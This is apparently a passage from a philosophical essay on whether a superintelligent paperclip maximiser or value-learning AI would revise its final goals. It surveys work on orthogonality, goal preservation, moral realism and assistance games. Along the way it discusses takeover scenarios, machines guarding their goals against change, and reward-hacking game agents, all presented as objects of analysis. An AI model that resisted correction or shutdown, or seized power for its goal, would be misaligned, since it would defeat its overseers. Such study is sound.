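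In a stranger case, the maximiser expects to meet hostile machines that will want to hurt it, so it publicly changes its utility function to make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make huge numbers of them to torment it. This outcome is terrible under its new utility function, but it satisfies the original one, which valued paperclips of any colour.

A series of such bargains can also go badly wrong. Suppose a paperclip maximiser allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and to establish trust, they both adopt a goal that weights the two products equally. They then meet a third machine, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. Peace would allow so many more thumbtacks that agreeing is worthwhile by their shared goal. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change was an improvement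 by the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by refusing, as a condition of the first bargain, any later change that would be worse by its original goal. However, a thumbtack maximiser might hesitate to trust a partner that could still refuse changes on those grounds.

In the most extreme environment that Miller and colleagues consider, many machines with the same technology compete for scarce resources, don't coordinate to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each can gain a small advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a more attractive ally or a more frightening enemy. The survivors end up caring about almost nothing except being attractive allies or frightening enemies. But a machine far more powerful than anything around it doesn't need to impress anyone, so it would keep its goal.

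Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in which every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. The cases don't refute a weaker form, in which each pairing need only be possible in some environment. They also show that a paperclip maximiser would not always keep its goal. Omohundro had already allowed for some of these exceptions. In a passage that Miller and colleagues quote, he suggested that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even when revenge would harm its other goals, and show that function to an opponent to deter an attack.

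But the machine does not evaluate whether paperclips are worth making in any of these cases. It treats its final goal as something to trade, and judges each trade by how many paperclips it expects to result. The kidnapped machine adopted the goal of protecting forests this way. Revising a goal requires evaluating it first, so the machine changed its final goal without revising it. An observer might still think it had undergone a moral awakening, because it now sincerely wants to protect the forests for their own sake.

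### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can drop a goal without being instrumentally irrational. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The case for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. The paper argues that an agent who abandons a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

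Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers her some. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she declines when a friend offers her cake. She doesn't fail at her goal on Monday, because nobody offers her cake, or on Tuesday, because she no longer has the goal. If this is right, a paperclip maximiser that decided to stop caring about paperclips would not be making a mistake about the means to its goal.

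An obvious reply is that Ronya could see on Monday what would happen on Tuesday. Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will later lack the means to achieve one's goal. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, it is no longer trying to.

Critics discussed the paper with Southan in a LessWrong thread, *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*. One critic adapted another of the paper's examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one unless she presses it. On this view, means-irrationality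 consists in neglecting a necessary means, and it doesn't matter whether she still has the goal when the wall remains unpainted.

Other participants thought the paper's argument worked only for extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose a machine can choose between two actions that both produce 10 paperclips, but one also changes its goal to making cakes. If it considers only those 10 paperclips, it has no reason to prefer either action. If it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, it will avoid the action that changes its goal. Southan replied that short-sightedness was irrelevant. He suggested that an agent could look ahead and judge the future by its present goal, but regard failure at that goal as unimportant in a future where it no longer had the goal.

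That reply describes an agent that cares about not failing at its own goals. Such an agent can avoid failure by having fewer goals, but the paperclip maximiser cares about paperclips. Its utility function counts a paperclip made next Tuesday even if nobody wants it by then, so it still assigns a score of 1,000,000 to keeping its goal and 1,000 to dropping it. Marian's critic seems to be right about this kind of machine.

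The argument has more force against the general claim that every rational agent would preserve its goals. Some goals may be more like Ronya's, and Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies only to agents that score their whole future by their present utility function. Southan also stressed in the thread that he wasn't predicting that machines would abandon their goals, and he accepted that there might be other reasons to expect them to keep them. Even if he is right that the maximiser could drop its goal without being irrational, that wouldn't show it had judged the goal, since Ronya could have given up cake on a whim.

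### Goals that lose their meaning

A machine might also find that its goal no longer makes sense. Tegmark imagines programmers who tell a machine to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but after reaching a complete scientific understanding of human beings, it discovers that there is no such thing as a soul. Tegmark thinks that greater intelligence could reveal old goals to be misguided, meaningless or undefined, and that people often change their goals as they grow wiser.

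The example may not be quite what he needs. If there are no souls, the number of souls in heaven is zero whatever the machine does. Its goal is then well defined but impossible to achieve, and a machine completely certain of this would have no preference between any two actions. If it were only nearly certain, it would go on encouraging church attendance in case it was wrong. In either case, it has no reason to adopt a more sensible goal.

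De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives a better example of a goal that becomes undefined. A machine trained in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified in terms of the movement of atoms. The machine then replaces its model of the world with a quantum one, which may not include atoms at all. Its utility function takes descriptions of atoms as input, so the machine can no longer score anything until it finds a way to translate the function.

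De Blanc proposes a method for translating a machine's goal when its model of the world changes, and tries it on a very small case. A machine models its world as a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that there are five positions. A program searches for the match between the five new positions and the four old ones that best preserves what the machine would detect and where each move would take it. In the best match from ten runs, the new ends correspond to the old ends, and the new middle position corresponds about equally to the second and third old positions.

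The machine can now give each new position the score of the old position it matches, averaging where there is more than one. If $\phi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that new position $s$ corresponds to old position $s'$, the new utility function is

$$u_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,u_{\text{old}}(s').$$

This gives the right-hand end a score of 1 and everywhere else a score of 0, as common sense would suggest. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models of the world. He also recommends finding out how people reinterpret their values when they learn that the world is different from what they thought.

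These cases expose a gap in the argument that a machine would preserve its goal. A machine that is unsure what counts as a paperclip can't settle the question by asking which answer would lead to more paperclips, because it needs an answer before it can count them. It needs another criterion, such as de Blanc's principle that the new picture of the world should match the old one as closely as possible. Choosing what the goal should now mean is arbitration, though the programmers did most of it if they installed the matching rule in advance.

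*Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation*, a December 2025 blog post, goes much further and claims that no goal can stay fixed as a reflective agent's understanding grows. It gives the example of someone who set out to cure cancer in 1950, when people thought of it as one disease. That person has since learned that cancer is hundreds of diseases, so what counts as a cure has had to change. According to the post, agents can at most have stable constraints on how they reinterpret their goals.

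The example supports a weaker conclusion. A researcher who learns mid-career that there are many kinds of cancer has to decide which to work on and what would count as success, but she still wants people to stop dying of cancer. The post allows that a goal's meaning could remain stable if something besides learning held it in place, such as a privileged way of dividing up the world. So it argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee fixed goals, which is more plausible than the claim that fixed goals are impossible. Paperclips are also a relatively easy case, since physicists have revised their account of steel's composition several times without making paperclips harder to identify.

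Tegmark also thinks that a machine might come to understand the goal its programmers gave it, find it banal, and look for a way round it. He compares this to people using contraception even though they understand that evolution shaped them to pass on their genes. But as he says himself, people do this because they are loyal to their own feelings and not to the purpose those feelings evolved to serve. They want sex, and never had the goal of maximising their descendants. The comparison is therefore a good warning to programmers whose machine ends up wanting something other than what they intended, but it gives a machine that really does want paperclips no reason to stop.

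### Which operations it performs

The maximiser plans subgoals better than any human, and its plans can include changing its own final goal. It must represent that goal to compare a future in which it wants paperclips with one in which it wants forests. It therefore passes the weak version of the goal-reasoning test, which an ignorant agent might fail.

A paperclip maximiser settles doubtful cases only if its goal is vague, and even then it might do so by following a rule somebody gave it instead of by reasoning.

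A paperclip maximiser is a fixed-objective optimiser, so it has no standard by which to evaluate its goal. It could work out why the kidnapper thinks forests are worth more than paperclips, but only as the neighbour understood the man with the fairies. It would still judge every goal, including its own, by the number of paperclips. Since it never evaluates its goal, it can't revise it in the sense the test requires, so it fails the middle and strong versions.

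## Whether general intelligence would lead a system to revise its goals

Some philosophers doubt that a system that optimises a fixed objective could be as intelligent as the paperclip maximiser is supposed to be. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that a machine intelligent enough to escape human control would also be able to reflect on its goals, as people do.

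### Two meanings of intelligence

Their target is the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which they reconstruct as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it has to mean general intelligence, which is cognitive ability across virtually all the domains in which humans have it. The case for the first premise goes back to 1965, when I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one and leave people far behind. The second premise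 requires only instrumental intelligence, which is the sense Bostrom gave the word. For example, a chess program can get stronger while its goal stays the same.

If the word "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through, the argument is invalid, like reasoning that anyone with a licence may drive, so a man with a fishing licence may drive. Müller and Cannon add that the problem remains even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of a superintelligence's intelligence, and the rest might limit which goals it could keep.

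Häggström answers that all intelligence may be instrumental, in which case both premises would be about the same kind of intelligence. Even the maximiser that gave in to its kidnapper, and so lost its goal, reasoned only to maximise paperclips. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, and he sees no need for a second kind of intelligence until somebody produces a clear example.

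But an ability can very easily serve some goal or other. The surgeon's ability to question her ambition may serve her wish to live well, and may also lead her to give the ambition up. Calling that ability instrumental doesn't show that it could be combined with any goal, which the orthogonality thesis requires.

People who worry about AI may not need such a strong thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis more weakly, as roughly the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This could be true even if some goals were impossible for a general intelligence, and it leaves open whether maximising paperclips is one of them.

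### Soldiers, generals and wider frames

Müller and Cannon also consider whether a purely instrumental intelligence could be dangerous enough for the first premise. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, threatens nobody, because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. They call the things a system treats as relevant to its problem its frame. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply. It might even conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to win. It has to consider things outside the frame of chess moves to think of any of this.

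Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier receives an order and finds good ways to carry it out, and his problem hardly changes from one hour to the next. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because events in one part of the battlefield change what matters in another. She may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon think an AI would have to reason like the general to pose an existential threat. It seems arbitrary to them to suppose that such a machine could rethink its problem this broadly without noticing that its own goals were worth reflecting on.

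The general is a poor example for their purpose, though, because she is still trying to win the war. When she gives up a battle, she is planning subgoals, like the traveller who gives up a closed road. To evaluate her final goal, she would have to ask whether the war was worth fighting.

The maximiser also has a reason to investigate some questions and not others, because it looks for whatever affects the number of paperclips. Power stations affect it, and so do the plans of anyone who might interfere, but whether paperclips are worth making usually doesn't. Similarly, a detective may have to learn about banking, shipping and a family's history to solve a murder, without ever needing to ask whether murder is wrong.

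In a better example from Müller and Cannon, an adult playing chess against a young child may reflect that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She sets aside the goal of winning, and not in order to win something else. But she can do this because she also cares about the child. If winning at chess were all she cared about, she would find more ways to win by taking a wider view of the situation.

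### The thoughts of a Go machine

Müller and Cannon imagine a massively improved AlphaGo to show how strange it would be to combine general intelligence with a fixed goal. On the usual picture, this machine can think that it would win if it bribed its opponent, so it should rob a bank to get the money. It can also think that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly can't think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

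Häggström replies that a thought is weakly accessible to a machine that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to one that can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can by definition consider anything that people can, so all the thoughts on the list are weakly accessible to it. But intelligence does not make every thought strongly accessible, because it includes avoiding false conclusions. The more intelligent somebody is, for example, the less likely they are to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

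So it matters whether the ethical thoughts are true, and that depends on what words such as "better" and "utility" mean. One of the thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If utility means the number of Go games the machine wins, this is false, because "everything else being equal" holds the number of wins fixed, and so killing all humans would not change the utility.

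The words could instead refer to a standard other than the machine's goal. Häggström's examples are the number of violations of the Ten Commandments, and the total pleasure of all sentient beings minus their total suffering. The machine could agree that killing everybody would be worse by such a standard, but it would have no reason to care, since its goal is to win at Go. On a third reading, "better" means objectively better, whatever anyone's goals are, and it is much less clear how the machine would respond to that.

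Müller and Cannon's list also mixes different kinds of thought. One thought they say the machine couldn't have is that dominating the world would mean suppressing others, who might suffer. This is largely a prediction, and the machine would need it to work out who was likely to resist. The machine would also have a practical reason to prefer consistent goals, since it would win fewer games if it kept undoing its own work. The serious disagreement is over whether anything matters more than winning.

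A person could dismiss that thought without being stupid. Suppose a woman believes that kidnappers will release her children only if white wins a certain game of Go. She would bribe the person playing black without hesitation, and if somebody told her that superior play was more honourable, she would understand perfectly and carry on. The machine differs from her because it has no standard for weighing one goal against another, whereas she has compared honour with her children's lives and decided that the children matter more.

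Häggström also suggests that people's flexibility about their goals may be a symptom of confusion rather than greater intelligence. People don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try one aim after another and are easily swayed, whereas the machine has a clear final goal. The closest human comparison he gives for its dedication is a drug addict who robs his old mother to pay for heroin.

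This account describes some changes of goal well, such as that of the man who learned at the seaside that he didn't want to do nothing. But it assumes that people have fixed underlying goals that they gradually discover. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues that rational people don't have final goals and instead fit their actions to practices, which are networks of actions together with standards for judging them. Those standards develop as people use them. If people reason this way, someone who changes her aims needn't have been confused about anything.

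### Four ways out

Müller and Cannon ask what could prevent a generally superintelligent agent from reflecting on its goals or developing an ethics, and they consider four answers:

1. Intelligent agents are unable to reflect on goals.
2. They are able to, but would not do so.
3. They would reflect on their goals, but never revise them.
4. They would reflect on their goals and revise them, but not act on the new ones.

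They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. They think that even a person raised to count grains of sand could come to reject that goal.

The fact that humans revise their goals is good evidence against the claim that general intelligence rules out such revision. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a general intelligence might not revise its goals, because other general intelligences need not share every human trait, such as falling in love.

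Häggström rejects the first of the four answers because ethical reasoning is one of the domains in which a superintelligence must by definition exceed people. He rejects the fourth because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so a goal it never acted on wouldn't be its goal. On the second, he thinks a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals, but how often may depend on its design. People step back from their lives more than other animals do, and by wild extrapolation a superintelligence would do so even more. He mostly accepts the third answer, because of goal preservation.

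He dismisses the first answer too quickly. His maximiser compares paperclips with ecosystems only by counting paperclips, so it thinks about its goal without evaluating it. If a superintelligence must exceed people at evaluating its own final goals, the maximiser isn't superintelligent. If it need only exceed people at answering ethical questions, the maximiser may qualify, but it still can't evaluate its goals in the way Müller and Cannon had in mind.

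In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung relies on the second of these readings. Dung argues that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to act on them. If it wanted only paperclips, it could reconsider that goal but would have no motive to change it.

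Dung considers the objection that humans often revise their final goals. He replies that human final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. If so, humans revise their final goals less often than the objection claims, but the surgeon's ambition, and nearly everything else people care about, would not be final goals. He also replies that humans and machines are very different, so intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines even if they are not in people. That seems right, and it means neither side can settle the matter by citing humans.

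Some defenders of orthogonality instead cite AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, uses it as a theoretical case of a superintelligent agent with an essentially arbitrary goal. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation, but he argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too. Müller and Cannon agree that AIXI leaves no room for revising the reward, and they regard it as an example of instrumental intelligence for that reason. It is still awkward for their claim that widening the frame leads to reflection on goals, since AIXI has the widest frame imaginable and never reflects on its goal.

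### Whether there are moral truths to find

So far, "better" has meant either "better for the machine's goal" or "better by a standard the machine doesn't care about". Häggström concedes that this may be a mistake. Moral realism is the view that some things are objectively good or bad, and if it is true, a superintelligence might discover there are better things to do than make paperclips.

Moral realism would change the machine's behaviour only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could also learn the true morality, and anyone who learned it were compelled to act on it. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but admits that it would defeat most of his argument. It would also undermine his reply to Lindenfors, that a machine which gave up paperclips for a worthier goal had never really been a paperclip maximiser. He accepts that this reply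 was slightly circular, because it assumed that a superintelligence could have a stable final goal of making paperclips.

Müller and Cannon don't say that they are moral realists, although Häggström thinks their paper makes it obvious. They discuss the opposite view as a way to repair the argument about risk. If every goal is as good as every other, then nobody can really reflect on goals, and the orthogonality thesis holds for general intelligence too. They object that people who held this view could not even discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts moral realism and discusses ethics almost every day. His argument is stronger, because the climber who weighed her climbing against her family didn't need an objective morality to do it, and two people who share some goals can reason together in the same way.

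The Tall Order combines the question of whether there are moral truths that a capable reasoner would find with the separate question of whether finding them would motivate it.

Moral realists often compare moral truths with mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about moral values. Nobody can see or touch the truths of calculus, but the maximiser must know them to build its factories. It would be odd if it could discover every other kind of abstract truth but not moral truths.

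However, false moral beliefs may not reduce the number of paperclips a machine makes, whereas mistakes in calculus will, because the bridges it builds will fall down. The machine could remove every contradiction from its moral beliefs and still be wrong. So even if there are moral truths, a machine that starts with false moral beliefs might never discover them.

Some people think history shows that intelligence leads to moral insight. In a summary of his paper, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence, because many of the physicists who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish and didn't need exceptional intelligence to see what was wrong with Hitler.

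The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more careful argument, which Dung discusses. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits. If he is right, engineers might find it hard to build a highly intelligent machine that lacked moral sensitivity, although he doesn't claim it would be impossible.

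Language models provide better evidence that a machine can learn what people regard as right and wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites research showing that these models consistently understand morality well, and concludes that nobody should assume without argument that a superintelligence would understand it poorly. A machine that destroys the world because it takes an instruction too literally now looks less likely than it once did.

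*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion. It used a language model to classify the reasons for problematic decisions by fictional machines, drawing on 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction. Misinterpreted directives accounted for 14.8 per cent and a lack of empathy for only 0.5 per cent. It also reports that a real model, given the paperclip scenario, understood the ethics and the human intentions involved, and takes this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis is about a system's goals, and a model can understand why people would object to becoming paperclips without sharing their objection.

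### Whether finding them would move it

Müller and Cannon consider a machine that knows it should pursue a different goal but has no motivation to do so. They point out that philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Kant thought that a more rational being would see more clearly what is moral and be more motivated to do it, whereas Hume thought that beliefs alone do not motivate anyone. They also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. Those two questions seem beside the point, because the maximiser has plenty of motivation to make paperclips and lacks only moral motivation.

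Moral internalism is the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. On a strong version, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. The Tall Order depends on both views, but the survey figures don't show how many metaethicists hold both, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

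Dung's main point is that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true. Suppose a professor of moral philosophy gives excellent advice and always knows what she ought to do, but is completely unmoved by it. Internalists don't usually deny that she could exist. They say she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she is only using "ought" to report what other people call right. They would have to say the same of a machine that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but its lack of genuine moral judgements wouldn't stop it from killing everyone.

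An internalist could respond that making genuine moral judgements is part of intelligence, so a machine that can't make them isn't superintelligent. Dung thinks that when internalists deny that someone makes genuine moral judgements, their reason is the person's motivation, not a lack of intelligence. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people only if they are psychologically normal or practically rational. A paperclip maximiser may be neither, and even if a moral judgement moved it a little, its desire for paperclips might easily be stronger.

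Bostrom likewise maintained that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. He offered three ways it could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override anything such beliefs led it to want. An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs. Or somebody might build a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponded to human beliefs and desires. He added that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

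Critics object that when Bostrom appeals to standing desires, he assumes that an overriding desire would stay overriding however intelligent the agent became, which is the point in dispute. Suppose a man has an overwhelming craving for a drug, and doctors find a way to make him far more intelligent. Perhaps he would go on craving it, but nobody could know this in advance.

The criticism is correct if Bostrom meant to prove the orthogonality thesis. If he meant only that someone can reject Hume's view of motivation and still accept the thesis, the appeal works, because a belief can motivate without overriding every desire. His suggestion about a missing faculty has a similar limit, because Müller and Cannon could accept it and say that a machine without that faculty isn't generally intelligent.

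Dung also offers some evidence for orthogonality from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as possible from a function that its designers specify. Engineers can train systems to excel at maximising more or less any such function, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to go in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as their designers intended. Dung leaves open whether the same would hold for a system that could handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Müller and Cannon are discussing that kind of system, so the evidence doesn't yet apply to their argument.

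Many people feel that a machine as intelligent as a paperclip maximiser would see that making paperclips is pointless. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026) reports that people robustly tend to infer moral competence, and even moral motivation, from a machine's intelligence. The feeling may be correct, but people would probably have it even if it were wrong.

If a machine did find the true morality and act on it, people might not like the result. *Against Coercion* points out that it would follow objective values whatever its designers wanted. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a world in which only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have strong reason to convert all the matter it could into whatever form produced the most pleasure, and human brains are an inefficient form. Such a machine might pass the strong version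 of the goal-reasoning test, but passing would not guarantee that it was safe.

### Between one goal and any goal

Häggström credits Armstrong with the more useful approach of asking where a superintelligent machine that keeps revising its goal might stop. On the orthogonality thesis it could stop at almost any goal, and on the Tall Order it could stop only at the true morality. The machine might also go on changing its goal for ever, or there might be several stopping places. Two nationalists from rival countries, for example, might each think for a thousand years and reach consistent values, but still disagree about whose country comes first.

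*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises Armstrong's paper for overlooking the middle of this range. Armstrong argues against the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, but someone can reject orthogonality without claiming anything so strong. Totschnig does so in *Fully autonomous AI*, where he argues that a general AI may very well come to change its final goal as it develops its understanding of the world. He presents this as a general possibility and doesn't claim that anyone could build such a machine today. The human cases are good evidence for that kind of claim.

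Other writers expect the range of goals to be narrow for reasons that have little to do with reflection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values, whereas perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms make good decisions. This is a good reason to expect an evolved animal to care about food and danger, but a weaker one to expect the same of a machine whose designers chose what to reward. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, grants that pure reason can't compel a mind that starts with no assumptions, but argues that when agents compete, those whose goals favour becoming more intelligent will tend to outlast those that want paperclips. If so, paperclip maximisers might become rare even if none of them ever revised its goals.

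### The blind spot

Another argument against the maximiser doesn't appeal to moral truth and concerns only how well the machine could think. A modest version holds that a truly intelligent agent would plan far ahead, consider everyone its actions affect and avoid doing anything irreversible, because all of this helps with any goal. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls this the "intelligence-completeness thesis" and rejects it by appealing to the orthogonality thesis, but anyone who accepts the first thesis would presumably reject the second. A more direct answer is that a maximiser would consider the people it affected only as long as they could stop it.

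*On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* goes further, arguing that the best possible maximiser would never question its goal, because doing so might lead to fewer paperclips. So it must be unable to doubt itself on that subject. But general intelligence depends on carrying ideas from one field to another, connecting things that seem unrelated and noticing what one doesn't know. A mind that couldn't do these things on one subject should think worse about others too, which would leave it closer to a collection of specialised programs. The post admits that the consequences of such a restriction are uncertain.

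The argument is quite plausible for a machine with a filter blocking every thought that might lead to doubts about paperclips. An accountant whose employer forbade her to wonder whether the company was honest would probably make strange mistakes in the accounts. Likewise, the filter might have to block thoughts about ethics, and then about why people get angry, which would make the machine a bad negotiator.

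A paperclip maximiser doesn't need to filter out arguments against its goal. It can read every book that argues against devoting a life to paperclips, summarise them all fairly, and predict exactly which arguments will persuade its makers. Nothing is missing from its beliefs, but none of them gives it a reason to stop making paperclips. It lacks only a standard for judging whether paperclips are worth making, and it isn't obvious why that should make it worse at physics.

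Researchers could help test this argument by training two groups of systems on the same data with the same computing power, but training one group never to question a particular goal. They would then compare the groups on tasks unrelated to that goal. If the argument is right, the restricted systems should do worse, especially on tasks that require connecting distant fields, even when they know as much about ethics as the others. A third group, trained never to question something trivial, would show whether any restriction has this effect. The post offers no results of this kind. Railton's point about psychopaths is the nearest thing to evidence, but a brain impairment could damage both moral and other abilities without either depending on the other.

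The post's author claimed that an army of true general intelligences would beat an army of specialised ones, because war requires creativity, a view of the big picture and a sense of which goals come first. A commenter replied that an AI built to win a war presumably wouldn't need to question that goal in order to win. War does require those abilities. A good commander has to doubt her maps, her allies and her favourite plan, and decide which towns to defend, but she can do all of this by asking what will help her win.

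## Systems that are uncertain of their goals or have none written down

A paperclip maximiser starts with a written goal. Engineers could instead build a machine that has to work out its goal by watching people. Language models, which already exist, have no written goal of this kind but can discuss their aims at length. Both look more like a reflective person than the maximiser does, because their aims can change with what they see or read.

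### Learning what to value

A machine's designers could give it a pool of possible utility functions, with a probability for each, instead of a single one. *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed this as an alternative to reinforcement learning. The LessWrong page *Value learning* explains Dewey's worry that a machine trained on rewards may collect them without doing what its designers value, like the game-playing systems that went in circles for points.

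A value learner chooses the action $a$ that makes this sum largest:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of what the machine might do and observe, and $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability of that history if the machine takes action $a$. $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability the machine would give to the utility function $U$ after that history. A paperclip maximiser is the special case in which one $U$ always has probability 1. For any other value learner, the score of a possible future depends partly on what the machine would have learned by then about what is valuable.

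*Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that can deliver a customer's sandwich to either their home or their workplace. If the drone saw the customer leaving the office, it could treat that as evidence about which delivery was worth making.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. That reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants. Only the human can observe $\theta$, but both players know the prior probability of each value. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot about $\theta$ and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming in either behaviour.

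The human may also act differently because the robot is watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's beliefs affect its behaviour, so the human's best strategy depends on those beliefs too. For example, a woman who knows that her robot is unsure whether she wants paperclips might throw one away in front of it to show that she doesn't.

### Paperclips or pins

Suppose her machine assigns a probability of 0.6 that she wants paperclips and 0.4 that she wants pins. It can make 100 of either in an afternoon, and each one counts as 1 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 = 60 for paperclips and 0.4 × 100 = 40 for pins, so the machine starts on paperclips.

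Then it sees her drop a paperclip in the bin. According to its model of her, she would do this with a probability of 0.1 if she wanted paperclips, because people sometimes throw away bent ones, and 0.6 if she wanted pins. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the probability that she wants pins is now

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.24}{0.30} = 0.8.$$

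Paperclips are now worth 20 and pins 80, so the machine switches to pins. It would have switched after any evidence that was more than one and a half times as likely if she wanted pins as it was if she wanted paperclips.

The machine also has a reason to ask her. If asking takes as long as making five items, asking first and then making the right thing gives 95, which is better than 60 before it saw the bin and 80 afterwards.

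But the machine can't infer a goal its designers left out. If they never thought of staples, it assigns a probability of 0 to her wanting staples, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the evidence by 0. Even if she threw out every paperclip and pin in the house, the machine would still be choosing between those two.

### What a value learner cannot question

The machine passes the weak version of the goal-reasoning test because it has a description of its goal and can work out what it would do if she wanted something else. This is how it determines that a question is worth asking.

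It does not pass the strong version, although it gave up paperclips after judging them by her preferences. It had made paperclips only because she probably wanted them, just as the traveller bought a bus ticket only to make the visit. Its final goal is to give her what she wants, and it never considers whether that is worth doing. It would make the pins just as carefully if she wanted to hide them in her neighbour's carpet.

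Someone could say the same of the surgeon who gave up her ambition out of concern for her patients, and conclude that this concern was her final goal all along. But she can question that concern too, for instance by asking whether it has made her a worse mother, while the machine has nothing to weigh the woman's preferences against.

In the 2016 version of the assistance game, $\theta$ also never changes. Suppose the surgeon had a robot assistant that spent ten years learning that she wanted to protect her record. When she decided that the ambition was silly and began to teach, the robot would assume her preference was still the same and weigh her new behaviour against ten years of earlier evidence, so it might keep turning away risky patients for quite a while. If designers let $\theta$ change over time, the robot would follow her revisions more quickly, but she would still be the one making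 them.

The machine's rule for learning goals stays fixed. Its designers chose the possible goals, their starting probabilities and how to interpret each piece of evidence. They could let the machine adjust those too, but a further rule would then have to govern the adjustments, which would move the regress of standards up a level without ending it. The machine would also resist a change to its learning rule that made it likely to serve her worse, just as a realistic maximiser protects its goal.

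In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) compares this kind of learning to the way children acquire values. The comparison is fair for small children, but a girl who learned honesty from her father can later catch him lying and think he ought to stop. The machine can't judge the woman in this way, because it can use her behaviour only as evidence of what she wants.

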